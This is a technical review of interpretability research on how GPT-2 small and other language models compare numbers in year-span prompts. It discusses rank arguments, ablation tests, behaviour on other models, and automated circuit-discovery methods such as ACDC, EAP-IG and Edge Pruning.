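The same argument in terms of matrices also shows how many neurons a sharp comparison would need. Let $s$ be the start year and $y$ a possible end year. Write $a_k(s)$ for the neuron's activation when the start year is $s$, and $u_k(y)$ for the amount by which its vector $w_k$ raises the logit of $y$. The table for neuron $k$ is then

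$$T_k(s,y) = a_k(s)\,u_k(y)$$

Every row of this table is a multiple of the same list $u_k$, so the table has rank one. The rank of any table is the smallest number of rank-one tables that add up to it, so the sum of ten neurons' tables has rank at most ten.

A sharp threshold table has a 1 wherever $y$ is greater than $s$ and a 0 elsewhere. Subtracting the row for 33 from the row for 32 leaves a single 1, in the column for 33. Each pair of neighbouring rows isolates a different column in this way, so no row is a combination of the others. The table has 97 rows, one for each start year, so its rank is 97, and an exact copy would need at least 97 neurons.

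An invented example with four years illustrates how simple neurons can combine. It is not a finding about GPT-2. Suppose that neuron $k$ has an activation of 1 when YY is at least $k$ and 0 otherwise, and that it lowers the logit of year $k$ by 1 and affects no other year. Neuron 2 on its own gives this table:

| YY | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
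| 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

It never raises a later year, and its effect is limited to one column. But the sum of all four neurons is a perfect comparison:

| YY | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If YY is 2, neurons 1 and 2 are active and make years 1 and 2 less likely, which leaves years 3 and 4 as the most likely answers. If YY is 4, there is no correct answer.

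A table that changes more gradually than the sharp threshold needs fewer neurons, but it may not make the model prefer the right years. For example, the table $y - s$ has a rank of only two and is positive for exactly the right years. However, $s$ is the same for every end year in a row, so subtracting it doesn't change which years the model prefers. Only $y$ affects the preference, so the model would favour 99 after every start year. To move the cutoff along with the start year, the neurons have to change the end years' scores relative to each other from row to row.

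The ten top neurons can't produce a sharp cutoff for all 97 start years, though 100 or 200 could in principle. MLP 10 doesn't have to produce a perfect cutoff alone, because MLPs 9 and 11 also contribute to the logits. A single neuron can contribute to the comparison, but its own table can't contain a cutoff that moves with the start year. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, which is mainly about learned features that imitate the MLPs, is therefore wrong to describe each of the three top neurons as showing clear greater-than behaviour.

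The sum also doesn't show what each neuron contributes. In the four-year example, suppose instead that neuron $k$ is active only when YY is $k$, and that it raises every year after $k$ by 1. The sum is the previous table with 1 added to every cell, so the model's preferences among the years are unchanged. But these neurons form a lookup table, which has a separate entry for each start year and doesn't use the fact that 3 lies between 2 and 4. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that their circuit could work this way, with the heads supplying YY and the MLPs retrieving a memorised set of later years.

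### Does the model use the order of the years?

One way to tell a comparison from a lookup table is to check whether the model represents years in numerical order and uses that order. Hanna and colleagues looked for this order with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. For 97 prompts, one for each start year, they plotted the input to each late MLP along its two main directions.

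The points lay in order, with the start year increasing clockwise. The output of a7.h10 showed the same structure, but the output of a7.h8, a head outside the circuit, did not. The ordering is already present in the embeddings of the two-digit tokens, although 02 to 09 form a separate cluster there, so the heads only need to bring the two groups together and copy the result to the end of the sentence.

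An ordered PCA plot doesn't prove that the MLPs use the order. To test this, Hanna and colleagues removed the directions that PCA had found, and performance barely changed. They then tried a more thorough method, LEACE, which alters activations so that no linear formula can predict a chosen quantity from them better than a constant guess. Using LEACE to erase YY from the heads' output lowered the probability difference from 81.7% to 64.7%.

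The model thus kept about four-fifths of its score, even though giving the heads' values the 01-input disrupts the circuit completely. The 01-input supplies a definite wrong year. LEACE removes only the information about YY that a linear formula can recover, without replacing it, and the MLPs' nonlinear neurons may be able to use what is left.

The result also depends on what LEACE erased, which the paper doesn't specify. If the target was YY as a single number, LEACE would remove any overall scale from early to late years but could leave much of the spike that the heads write at "32". That spike points in a different direction for each year, so a lookup table could use it without any scale. This might also explain why removing two PCA directions out of 768 had so little effect. The ordered representation would then be a by-product of the embeddings that this task hardly uses, but Hanna and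 colleagues' experiments can't confirm that.

The input side of the MLPs remains unexplained. Each neuron's fixed vector shows which years the neuron raises or lowers, but not what makes it active for some start years and inactive for others. Hanna and colleagues say they can't conclusively explain how the MLPs compute greater-than, and suggest that the mechanism lies between memorisation and general mathematical knowledge.

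In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) got further with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a newer and much larger model. They asked it for the maximum of two two-digit numbers. Its representations of numbers also lie on a curve, but Hindupur and colleagues found a single straight direction for each number that controls the answer. When they replaced the value along such a direction with one from another prompt, the model often changed which of the two numbers it chose.

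They traced the comparison to 12 MLP neurons in two consecutive layers. Neurons in the earlier layer compare the numbers within limited ranges or detect that a number lies in a certain range. Neurons in the next layer combine these results and respond according to which number is larger, across the whole range tested. This is consistent with the rank argument, because both numbers are in the input and the neurons only have to indicate which is larger. GPT-2, by contrast, has only one number in the input and has to adjust the logits of a hundred possible end years.

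Hindupur and colleagues note that their experiments mostly show that changing these directions is enough to change the answer. They don't claim that the model needs the directions, since it may have other ways to solve the task. Hanna and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 needs its ordered directions by removing them, and found that the model could largely do without them. A closer equivalent of the Qwen experiment would be to move a prompt's activations along the ordered curve, for example from the position for 32 to the position for 60, and check whether the cutoff in the predicted years moves too.

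## Which other prompts and models use the same mechanism (2023 to 2026)

All the evidence for the year-span circuit comes from one sentence template, so the circuit might compare numbers in general, or it might only complete sentences of that kind. Hanna and colleagues tried a range of other prompts on GPT-2 small, in tests they describe as mostly qualitative. Like the original, each prompt stops partway through a number so that a two-digit token can finish it.

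In the table, the last column gives the share of the model's own performance that remained when they ablated everything outside the year-span circuit.

| Prompt | Sensible continuation | What GPT-2 predicts | Share recovered by the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The [noun] started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17 | Above YY | Above YY | 98.8% |
| The price of that [luxury good] ranges from 17YY to 17 (in dollars) | Above YY | Above YY | 88.9% |
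| 1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17 | Above YY | Above YY | 67.8% |
| The [noun] ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17 | Below YY | Above YY | Over 90% |
| The [noun] lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7 | Below YY | Above YY | Over 90% |
| 17YY is smaller than 17 | Above YY | YY itself | GPT-2 uses other components |
| 1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 16YY, 16 | Below YY | Both sides of YY about equally | GPT-2 uses other components |
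| 1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17 | 05 | Often YY + 1 (here 04) | GPT-2 uses other components |

### Prompts on which the circuit works

GPT-2 has a probability difference of at least 69% on each of the first three prompts. The "started" and "ended" sentence is an easy test because it gives the start and end years of an event. The price range is a harder test because its nouns are goods, such as a necklace, a fridge or a painting, and nothing in the sentence has a duration. The circuit still recovers 88.9% of the model's performance on the price range, although an appendix to the same paper gives a figure above 90%.

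*Beyond Patching* reaches a similar conclusion by a different method, comparing how twelve tasks depend on the model's weights. The year and price prompts form their own group. The attention heads that support both tasks are mainly a9.h1 and a10.h7, but only a9.h1 belongs to the 2023 circuit. According to the text, the pair has no detectable effect on the other ten tasks, but the accompanying table shows significant negative effects on several of them, the largest on the "Mary" and "John" sentences.

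The year-span circuit is only part of the circuit for the rising sequence. When Hanna and colleagues repeated the path-patching search on this prompt, they found that MLP 8 also relied on MLP 7, which relied on a7.h11 and a6.h1. Adding these three components raised the recovered share from 67.8% to 90.3%. These components may help the model detect that the earlier numbers are rising, but no experiment tests this.

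### Prompts on which it activates wrongly

GPT-2 predicts a start year after 1732 for a war that ended in 1732, although the war must have started in 1732 or earlier. Path patching identifies the same components here as in the original task. The model makes the same mistake with BC dates, where later years have smaller numbers. Giving a circuit component the 01-input improved the model's answers on both prompts, presumably because the component then also made numbers below YY more likely.

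Faithfulness measures agreement with the model, whether or not the model is right, which is why the recovered share can be above 90% on a task that the model gets wrong. These two prompts are good evidence about what the circuit does, because they separate the size of the number from the meaning of the sentence. The circuit makes larger numbers more likely even where the sentence calls for smaller ones.

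Hanna and colleagues also looked for a default behaviour, using prompts that call for neither a larger nor a smaller number. They listed $N$ random years from one century and left the next year unfinished. When the list was short, GPT-2 mostly continued with a number above the last one. The share of continuations below it rose smoothly as the list grew and reached 50% at $N = 20$. A model that ignored the last number would average roughly 50%, so by then the preference for larger numbers had disappeared.

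The year-span circuit produced this default too. One plausible reason is that numbers in ordinary text often rise, as in dates, page ranges and numbered lists. On this view, GPT-2 predicts a larger number unless something in the context suggests otherwise, and the circuit activates without the model first identifying that the sentence calls for a later year.

### Prompts on which it stays inactive

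Context can switch the circuit off. Five falling numbers were enough to remove GPT-2's preference for larger numbers, while a random list had to be about 20 numbers long. After the falling numbers, GPT-2 spread its predictions about evenly around the last number, even though the next number should have been smaller.

The prompt "17YY is smaller than 17" is the hardest to reconcile with the idea of a general greater-than mechanism. It is the only prompt that states the relation in words, and the circuit could solve it, yet GPT-2 always answers with YY itself. GPT-2 can probably locate YY, because the century appears just before YY and again at the end, as in the year-span sentence. Many language models contain induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. Such a head would find YY in either sentence, and if it then simply copied YY to the output,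 it would produce GPT-2's wrong answer.

Hanna and colleagues report that GPT-2 used entirely different heads and MLPs on the prompts where the circuit stayed inactive. They show the model's predictions for these prompts but not the patching results, so it is hard to judge how complete the separation is.

When the circuit is active, it makes numbers above YY more likely, both in prompts about years or prices and in bare lists of numbers. But GPT-2 doesn't reliably activate it when a larger number is required, and often activates it when one isn't. "Computes greater-than" therefore describes the circuit's effect on the output much better than it describes any understanding of the sentence.

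### Memorised answers or a comparison of numbers?

The MLPs could produce this effect either by memorising which numbers follow each YY or by using YY's position in the order of numbers.

One argument for a lookup table is that it would be small, since the dataset has only 97 start years and 100 possible endings. GPT-2's training data must also contain a great many year spans to learn it from. The entries could be filed under the token YY, regardless of whether the prompt is about a war or a dynasty. Once the heads had passed on "32", the same entry would work for a year, a price or a list, so success on new prompts doesn't count against memorisation. A table that stores only later numbers would also explain why GPT-2 can't reverse the comparison for "ended" and "started", and would fit the earlier finding that removing the ordered directions from the model's activations barely affected performance.

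Some of the most important neurons in MLP 10 treat whole ranges of neighbouring years alike, which is evidence for comparison. This pattern is more likely if the mechanism uses numerical order than if it stores an independent entry for each year in a table. The embeddings also place most two-digit numbers in order, so the circuit could use that order. The failure on "smaller" prompts doesn't rule out comparison, because a circuit could rely on the order of numbers and still work in only one direction.

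The ranges alone are weak evidence, since a table whose entries shared neurons to save space could look the same.

 Neither reading has a decisive experiment behind it.

Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism between general mathematical ability and simple memorisation. They argue that it falls short of general ability because there is no causal evidence for the ordered representations, and GPT-2 fails at related operations such as less-than and equal-to. But they also think it involves more than memorisation. Even if the MLPs only look up stored answers, GPT-2 has to detect, however imperfectly, that a prompt requires a larger number, find the number to compare with, and activate a dedicated set of components.

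This verdict combines two questions: how flexibly GPT-2 activates the circuit across contexts, and whether the MLPs get from YY to the later years by memorisation or comparison. A model could retrieve memorised answers very flexibly. Training a model on text that omits certain start years from every year span and price range could separate memorisation from comparison. A lookup table would have no entries for the missing numbers, whereas a mechanism based on numerical order should handle them about as well as their neighbours.

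### Pythia models during training

Pythia is a family of language models trained on the same data, with copies saved at many points in training. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, used it to follow four tasks, including year spans, over 300 billion tokens of training. They measured behaviour in models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters and searched for circuits in those of up to 2.8 billion. For each saved copy, they ran an automated search for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

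Models with more than about 160 million parameters learned the year-span task at roughly the same rate, regardless of size. In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion training tokens, and the models could complete year spans immediately afterward. Successor heads, which make the next item in a series more likely to be predicted, appeared at about the same time.

That timing is consistent with induction heads finding YY, but it doesn't prove that they do, since many abilities develop early in training. The link to successor heads looks even weaker, because their characteristic behaviour later declined while performance on year spans did not. Tigges and colleagues suggest that fewer heads might be doing the job with a larger effect on the output. In the 160-million-parameter model, the main successor head, a5.h9, lost this behaviour late in training as a11.h0 gained more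 of it.

Larger models also had larger circuits. For year spans, the correlation between model size and the average number of nodes in the circuit was 0.9, the highest of the four tasks. However, the comparison covers only a few model sizes, and larger models have more components to begin with.

Tigges and colleagues conclude more broadly that the algorithm stays the same even when individual heads change roles, but they tested this only for the "Mary" and "John" task. They also left the MLPs out of their analysis of components, on the grounds that researchers understand the general behaviour of MLPs poorly. In GPT-2 the MLPs do the comparing, so the Pythia results give little evidence about whether the central step is the same.

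### Three models with a billion active parameters

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) tested year spans in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only 8 of the 64 MLPs in a layer. All three models gave a later year as their top answer on 99.6% of 500 prompts.

In each model, Xu chose the five heads that attended most selectively from the end of the prompt to YY, then replaced their outputs with averages over the prompts. The logit margin in the table is the average logit of the years above YY minus that of the years below it.

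| Model | Change in accuracy | Original logit margin | Change in logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | −68.6 points | 4.3 | not given |
| OLMo 1B | −0.6 points | 5.0 | −1.98 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | −4.6 points | 4.8 | −2.33 |

Ablating five random heads from the same layers had almost no effect on accuracy in any of the models. Pythia 1B thus depends heavily on a few heads that attend to YY, much as GPT-2 does. One of those heads is an induction head, but it is not the model's strongest.

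The chosen heads matter in the other two models, since the logit margins fell by about 40% in OLMo and by nearly half in OLMoE. The rest of the information may travel through heads that Xu did not select. The two models look very different on accuracy alone, but accuracy is a poor measure here because the start years stop at 88, so always answering "95" would score 100%.

Xu argues that OLMoE builds its comparison mainly on previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. Ablating eight of these lowered accuracy by 6.0 points, compared with 4.6 for the heads that attend to YY, a difference of seven prompts out of 500. But the logit margin fell slightly less for the previous-token heads (2.21 against 2.33), so the evidence that they are more important is weak. As in the Pythia study, the experiments test only heads, so any of the three models could still use its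 MLPs to compare the years.

### A smaller GPT-2, and a problem with tokens

DistilGPT-2 is a compressed version of GPT-2 small with half as many layers. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) reports that DistilGPT-2 retains 87.7% of GPT-2 small's performance on year spans. In GPT-2 small, the four MLPs that compare the years are in layers 8 to 11. DistilGPT-2 doesn't have these layers, so it must compare years with other components.

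The figure is less impressive than it sounds because the study measures the total probability of years above YY without subtracting the rest, so a model that spread its probability evenly over all two-digit years would average about 49%. The study also describes a different circuit from the 2023 one. It lists six heads, two in layers 0 and 1 that encode the year and others from layer 9 upwards that do the comparing. In the 2023 account, the main heads are in layers 5 to 9 and the MLPs do the comparing.

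The original prompt doesn't work for many newer models. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* reports 0% accuracy on year spans for Llama-3-8B, against 100% for GPT-2 small. Llama-3 splits a four-digit year into a three-digit token and a one-digit token, so "17" followed by another two-digit token presumably never appeared in its training data. The model outputs whitespace instead of digits, so its score doesn't measure its ability to compare numbers.

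### Number comparison in Qwen

The closest match to GPT-2's division of labour is in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Hindupur and colleagues found an attention head in this model that carries a number and MLPs that compare numbers. When asked to name the larger of two numbers, the model answered correctly for all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers.

Head 14 of layer 14 attends to the first number, whatever its value, and copies information about it to the position of the second. The MLPs in layers 14 and 15 then compare the two numbers. To test the head's role, Hindupur and colleagues patched one direction of its output from a prompt where the first number was larger into a prompt where the first number was smaller. This made the model choose the first number in 46% of cases. Patching the same direction in the residual stream just after the layer's attention heads raised the figure to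 71%, which suggests that the head is not the only source of this information.

The MLPs also produce different outputs. In GPT-2, the late MLPs directly raise the logits of the correct end years, while in Qwen the MLPs encode which of the two positions holds the larger number, and later layers use that to produce the answer. Patching activations from a prompt with 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10 therefore makes Qwen answer 3, because it still selects the first number but reads its value from the current prompt.

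Qwen extends the same method to three numbers. A second head in layer 14 helps bring the earlier numbers to the position of the third, where the MLPs record whether the third is the largest so far. A head in layer 20 then attends to the position of the maximum. This procedure is more flexible than any researchers have found in GPT-2's year-span circuit, which works with a single number and always favours larger ones.

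## Automated searches for the same circuit (2023 to 2026)

In the 2023 search for the year-span circuit, a person chose what to patch in each of many rounds. Conmy and colleagues noticed that most circuit studies follow the same routine. Researchers choose a behaviour and a way to measure it, decide how finely to divide the model, and then patch repeatedly until only the important connections remain. A program can do the repeated patching. Year spans were a convenient test for such programs because each prompt has a matching corrupted input and the results could be compared with the circuit already found by hand.

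### Removing edges one at a time

Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the logits. At each node it tries the incoming edges in turn, replacing what the edge carries with the value from the corrupted input. It then measures the KL divergence between the resulting output and the full model's. If $G$ is the full graph and $H$ is what remains of it so far, ACDC permanently removes edge $e$ when

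$$D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H\setminus e) - D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

Otherwise it puts the edge back. A higher threshold $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit.

ACDC keeps earlier removals in place as it runs later tests, so the order of the tests can matter. In the imaginary model with twin sub-circuits, cutting the first changes nothing, so ACDC removes it. The second is then indispensable, so ACDC keeps it. The resulting circuit is perfectly faithful but contains only half of the mechanism.

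On 100 year-span prompts, with a threshold of 0.01585, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 belong to the 262-edge version of the hand-found circuit, and they cover all five of its component types. A random choice of 68 edges would be expected to include fewer than one from that circuit. But ACDC found only 26% of the circuit's edges, so either it missed a lot or many of the 262 hardly matter. The second explanation is plausible because Conmy and colleagues had filled in the list by connecting every member of one group to every member of another. For this run, they report which edges ACDC found but not how well the model does the task with only those edges.

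One threshold gives only one point of comparison, so Conmy and colleagues also varied it and plotted the share of hand-found edges that a search recovers against the share of other edges that it wrongly includes. The area under this curve is 1 for perfect recovery and about 0.5 for guessing, though they joined the points pessimistically, which lowers the area. They included two older methods that work on nodes: Subnetwork Probing, which learns which nodes to keep, and HISP, which ranks them by gradients.

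| Method | Area when the search uses KL divergence | Area when it uses probability difference |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.853 | 0.461 |
| Subnetwork Probing | 0.806 | 0.812 |
| HISP | 0.693 | 0.706 |

ACDC did best with KL divergence and worst with probability difference, the measure used for the 68-edge result. This is probably because a search for a high probability difference discards any edge whose removal raises the score. The circuit's output can then be skewed further towards later years than the model's. KL divergence penalises departures from the model's output in either direction.

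### Estimating every edge from one gradient

ACDC needs a separate run of the model for each edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces all those runs with an estimate. It extends attribution patching, which Neel Nanda had proposed. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) tested EAP against ACDC.

The idea is that a small change in a function is roughly its slope times the change in its input. Patching the edge from node $u$ to node $v$ changes the input of $v$ by $z'_u - z_u$, the corrupted output of $u$ minus its clean output. The estimated effect on the loss $L$ (the task measure with its sign reversed) is therefore

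$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L$$

where $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$ on the clean prompt. Two forward runs provide all the outputs, and one backward run provides all the gradients. GPT-2 small has 157 node outputs and 445 node inputs in this graph, counting a head's query, key and value separately. All 32,491 edge scores are products of these.

In the four-node toy graph from the background section, the estimate is exact. Patching the edge from the input node to B changes B's input by 1 − 4 = −3, and the output rises by 3 for each unit added to B's input. The estimated change is therefore −9, which matches the actual drop from 48 to 39. The estimate is exact because the toy nodes only add and multiply by constants. GPT-2 has softmax functions and nonlinear neurons, so its slopes change between the original and patched inputs, and the estimate is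 only approximate.

Syed and colleagues found that EAP identified known circuits better than ACDC did. They called this surprising, since EAP only approximates the patching that ACDC carries out. They recommended running EAP first to discard most of the edges, then running ACDC on the rest.

### When the gradient is zero

In their 2024 study, Hanna and colleagues looked at cases where the slope at the clean input is misleading. Suppose a score depends on one variable as $M(x) = \min(x, 1)$, so it rises to 1 and then stays flat. If the clean value is 2.4 and the corrupted value is 0, patching lowers the score from 1 to 0, a change of −1. But the slope at 2.4 is zero, so EAP estimates no change.

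The fix is to average the slope at several points between the corrupted and clean values. This technique, called integrated gradients, comes from research on which parts of an input affect a model's output.

| Points where the slope is measured | Slopes | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 only (as in EAP) | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2, 2.4 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0.8, 1.6, 2.4 | 1, 0, 0 | −0.8 |
| 0.48, 0.96, 1.44, 1.92, 2.4 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | −0.96 |
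| Every point from 0 to 2.4 | 1 up to $x = 1$, then 0 | −1 |

Hanna and colleagues' method, EAP-IG, applies this to edges. If $x$ and $x'$ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, the score of an edge is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

With one step ($m = 1$), this is ordinary EAP. For a year-span prompt, only the token YY differs between the two inputs, so the steps move a single embedding from "01" towards, say, "32", through points that don't correspond to any real token. Because the blending happens at the model's input and not at the edge being scored, the estimate isn't exact even with many steps.

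Blending the whole input also lets EAP-IG detect components that can substitute for each other, which a search that patches one edge at a time would miss. In a second invented example, the score is $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$, with both variables at 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching either variable alone leaves the score at 1, so real patching gives both an effect of zero, as does EAP. EAP-IG moves both variables together, and the slope is 1 over half of the path, so each variable gets an attribution of −0.5.

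### How much the averaging helps

Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 year-span sentences, with the 01-input as the corrupted version. After scoring the edges, they built circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges, starting from the logits. At each step they added the edge with the largest absolute score among those leading into a node already in the circuit. Using absolute scores keeps components that work against the task. They then removed any nodes disconnected from the rest of the circuit.

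EAP-IG's circuits were more faithful than EAP's by about 0.1 at the small sizes that matter most. Faithfulness is normalised between the model's probability difference on corrupted prompts (−0.46) and on clean ones (0.81), so a gap of 0.1 is about 13 percentage points of probability difference. Scoring each edge by actually patching it was not clearly better than EAP-IG. The gap between EAP and EAP-IG was much larger on some other tasks, such as subject-verb agreement. EAP's gradients may remain fairly useful on year spans because GPT-2's average probability difference there is some way below 1, where the metric levels off.

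EAP-IG gave unfaithful year-span circuits with two steps but similarly good results with three or more, and Hanna and colleagues settled on five. A cruder method, which averages the gradients on the fully clean and fully corrupted prompts, did about as well as EAP-IG on every task except verb agreement.

The reason EAP-IG works is less clear. Its estimates of the effect of patching are only slightly more accurate than EAP's, and both are far off. Compared with EAP's ranking of the edges, its ranking agrees less with the one from real patching overall, and agrees more only among the top 50 or so. Hanna and colleagues conclude that getting those few edges right produces a faithful circuit.

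EAP-IG can also use KL divergence as its loss, which EAP can't do because it computes gradients on the clean prompt, where the unpatched model is compared with itself. The KL divergence there is at its minimum, so every gradient is zero.

### Learning which edges to keep

EAP and EAP-IG score each edge separately, then assemble a circuit from the scores. Edge Pruning, from *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024), chooses the edges jointly. It uses the patching rule from the background section, where $i_e$ is 1 for an edge in the circuit and 0 for any other, but lets $i_e$ take any value from 0 to 1. Gradient descent adjusts these values, which act as a mask over the edges, while the model's weights stay fixed. The training loss combines the KL divergence from the full model with a penalty for keeping too many edges. Randomness in the masks pushes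 most of them to exactly 0 or 1, and a final threshold rounds the rest.

Each node now receives its own mixture of clean and corrupted outputs, so the program can't use a single running total. It has to store every earlier component's output separately, which takes more memory. Bhaskar and colleagues also had to add a second mask that switches off whole nodes, because training with edge masks alone had trouble finding very small circuits.

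"Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning" used five sentence templates for year spans, with start years from 1100 to 2199. It trained on 150 examples and tested on 12,240 others, whereas earlier studies had searched and tested on the same examples. The corrupted sentences had a random start year instead of one ending in 01. Edge Pruning's circuits were considerably more faithful than those found by ACDC and EAP, especially at small sizes. They also did better on a measure that compares only the ten years on either side of the start year, so their advantage doesn't come just from favouring very late years.

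One of the smallest circuits has about 75 edges, or 0.23% of the total. With the output restricted to the hundred two-digit years, it has a probability difference of 0.44 and a KL divergence of 0.40. It puts clearly more probability on later years, using about as many edges as ACDC kept, but it matches the full model's output poorly. Bhaskar and colleagues chose it because it was small enough to draw, and note that their larger circuits perform better.

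They also removed single edges from a circuit and from the full model, and compared the effects. Every removal that affected the model also affected the circuit, but some affected only the circuit, perhaps because it lacked the model's backup components. When they repeated the search with different random starting values, it chose partly different edges.

*IBCircuit*, by Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), also trains a mask, but replaces the corrupted prompt with random noise during the search. For each component, the noise has the same average and spread as that component's activations over a batch of prompts. A learned weight for each edge sets how much of the real signal gets through. Training keeps the output close to the full model's while penalising the amount of information that gets through, and the edges with the highest weights form the circuit. The search therefore needs no corrupted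 sentences, though Bian and colleagues still use the 01-input to test the finished circuits. The noise still carries some information, because its average reflects what all year-span sentences have in common.

IBCircuit kept a probability difference above 50% and a KL divergence below 0.15 with very few edges, ahead of ACDC and EAP. When it selected whole attention heads instead, it did worse than ACDC in small circuits and matched it only above 70 heads, about half of the model's heads. Bian and colleagues suggest the task is harder to learn because it has no single right answer. This isn't very convincing, because the method trains on the model's whole output distribution, which is just as definite for years as for names.

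### Why overlap is weak evidence

Many of these comparisons treat the hand-found circuit as the correct answer. Hanna and colleagues tested this practice by taking the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-found year-span circuit. It was only 51% faithful. With their baselines, that corresponds to a probability difference of about 0.19, compared with 0.81 for the full model. The equivalent circuit for the "Mary" and "John" sentences was 0% faithful.

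Node overlap doesn't measure how the nodes are connected. In the toy graph, the chain from input to A to B to output contains every node, so its node overlap with the full graph is perfect, yet its normalised score is 50%. Edge overlap is stricter but weights all edges equally. On the verb-agreement task, at around 250 edges, EAP's circuit overlapped more than EAP-IG's with the circuit from real patching, but it was far less faithful. Hanna and colleagues attribute this to one crucial edge missing from EAP's circuit, which runs from the input embeddings to MLP 0.

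The year-span results also show the reverse problem, since Edge Pruning and IBCircuit both recovered the hand-found nodes somewhat less well than ACDC but found more faithful edge circuits. Judging the methods by overlap alone would have favored ACDC.

The hand-found circuits used to judge automated searches are themselves uncertain. Conmy and colleagues warn that these circuits probably include unnecessary edges and miss more important ones. Bhaskar and colleagues add that the researchers who found them tested one ablation at a time, without considering how the ablations interact. A search method that copied those mistakes would score higher on overlap with the hand-found circuits.

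In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) identify circuits without patching. They train a small network on ten examples to compress the outputs of the attention heads. Half the examples are ordinary prompts, and half are altered so that no sensible continuation exists. The network assigns each head's output a code, and the method includes a head in the circuit if many of its codes appear only on the ordinary prompts. This takes seconds, and it recovered the hand-found year-span circuit better than ACDC, Subnetwork Probing and HISP did.

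The resulting circuit has a probability difference of 76.5%, compared with 77.0% for the full model and 71.3% for the hand-found circuit. But O'Neill and Bui chose its size by maximising agreement with the hand-found circuit, so their search was not independent of it. They also ablated only attention heads, so all twelve MLPs stayed in place, including the four that compare the years. They list 40 heads for their circuit and 26 for the hand-found one, but 26 is the size of the "Mary" and "John" circuit, so these counts may not apply to the year-span task.

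Hanna and colleagues accept that overlap could measure completeness, but only if the hand-found circuit were itself complete.

### Years, prices and sequences

Researchers also use the overlap between two tasks' circuits to judge whether a model handles the tasks in the same way. To test this practice, Hanna and colleagues took the smallest circuit that was at least 85% faithful for each of several tasks, then ran each circuit on the other tasks. The tasks included year spans, as well as price ranges and rising sequences, which the 2023 circuit had largely handled.

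They measured overlap as the number of nodes or edges that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

| Comparison | Node overlap | Edge overlap | Faithfulness on each other's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the year, price and sequence circuits | 0.6 or more | About 0.4 | High in both directions |
| Between most other pairs of tasks | 0.25 or more | Often 0.05 to 0.15 | Near zero |

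Each circuit does the other task, which is better evidence for a shared mechanism than the overlap figures alone. Yet their edge overlap is only about 0.4. The price circuit had 300 edges and the sequence circuit 200, so this overlap would mean about 143 shared edges, fewer than half of those in the price circuit. Many of the other edges must be unnecessary or replaceable for the task the two circuits have in common.

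The high score for sequences looks like an improvement on 2023, when the year-span circuit recovered only 67.8% of the model's performance on them. Some of this improvement may come from how the score was calculated. The 2024 baselines for sequences are 0.90 and −0.75, which turn a plain ratio of 67.8% into a normalised score of 82%. Hanna and colleagues then divided each score by that of the task's own circuit. If that circuit were 85% faithful, the 82% would become 97%. A circuit as incomplete as the 2023 one could therefore have scored close to 100% in this comparison.

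Across all pairs of tasks, overlap and faithfulness are correlated, at 0.86 for nodes and 0.83 for edges. Most of this correlation comes from pairs whose circuits share either very little or a great deal. For pairs in between, overlap predicts faithfulness poorly. The price and sequence circuits have a node overlap of 0.64 and work well on each other's tasks. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a category (such as "gems" for diamonds) have a similar overlap of 0.58, but the category circuit scores 0.61 on capitals while the capital circuit scores only 0.2 on categories. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't reflect this difference.

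### Which methods lead

Each new method beat some older ones on year spans, but the studies used different rivals and different tests.

| Method | Compared on year spans with | Corrupted input in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | EAP, patching of single edges | Start year 01 | Ahead of EAP, about level with patching |
| Edge Pruning | ACDC, EAP | Random start year | Ahead of both |
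| IBCircuit (edges) | ACDC, EAP | Start year 01 | Ahead of both |

EAP-IG, Edge Pruning and IBCircuit all produce more faithful year-span circuits than EAP, and Edge Pruning and IBCircuit also beat ACDC. None of the three studies compares these methods with one another on this task, so it is unclear which is best.

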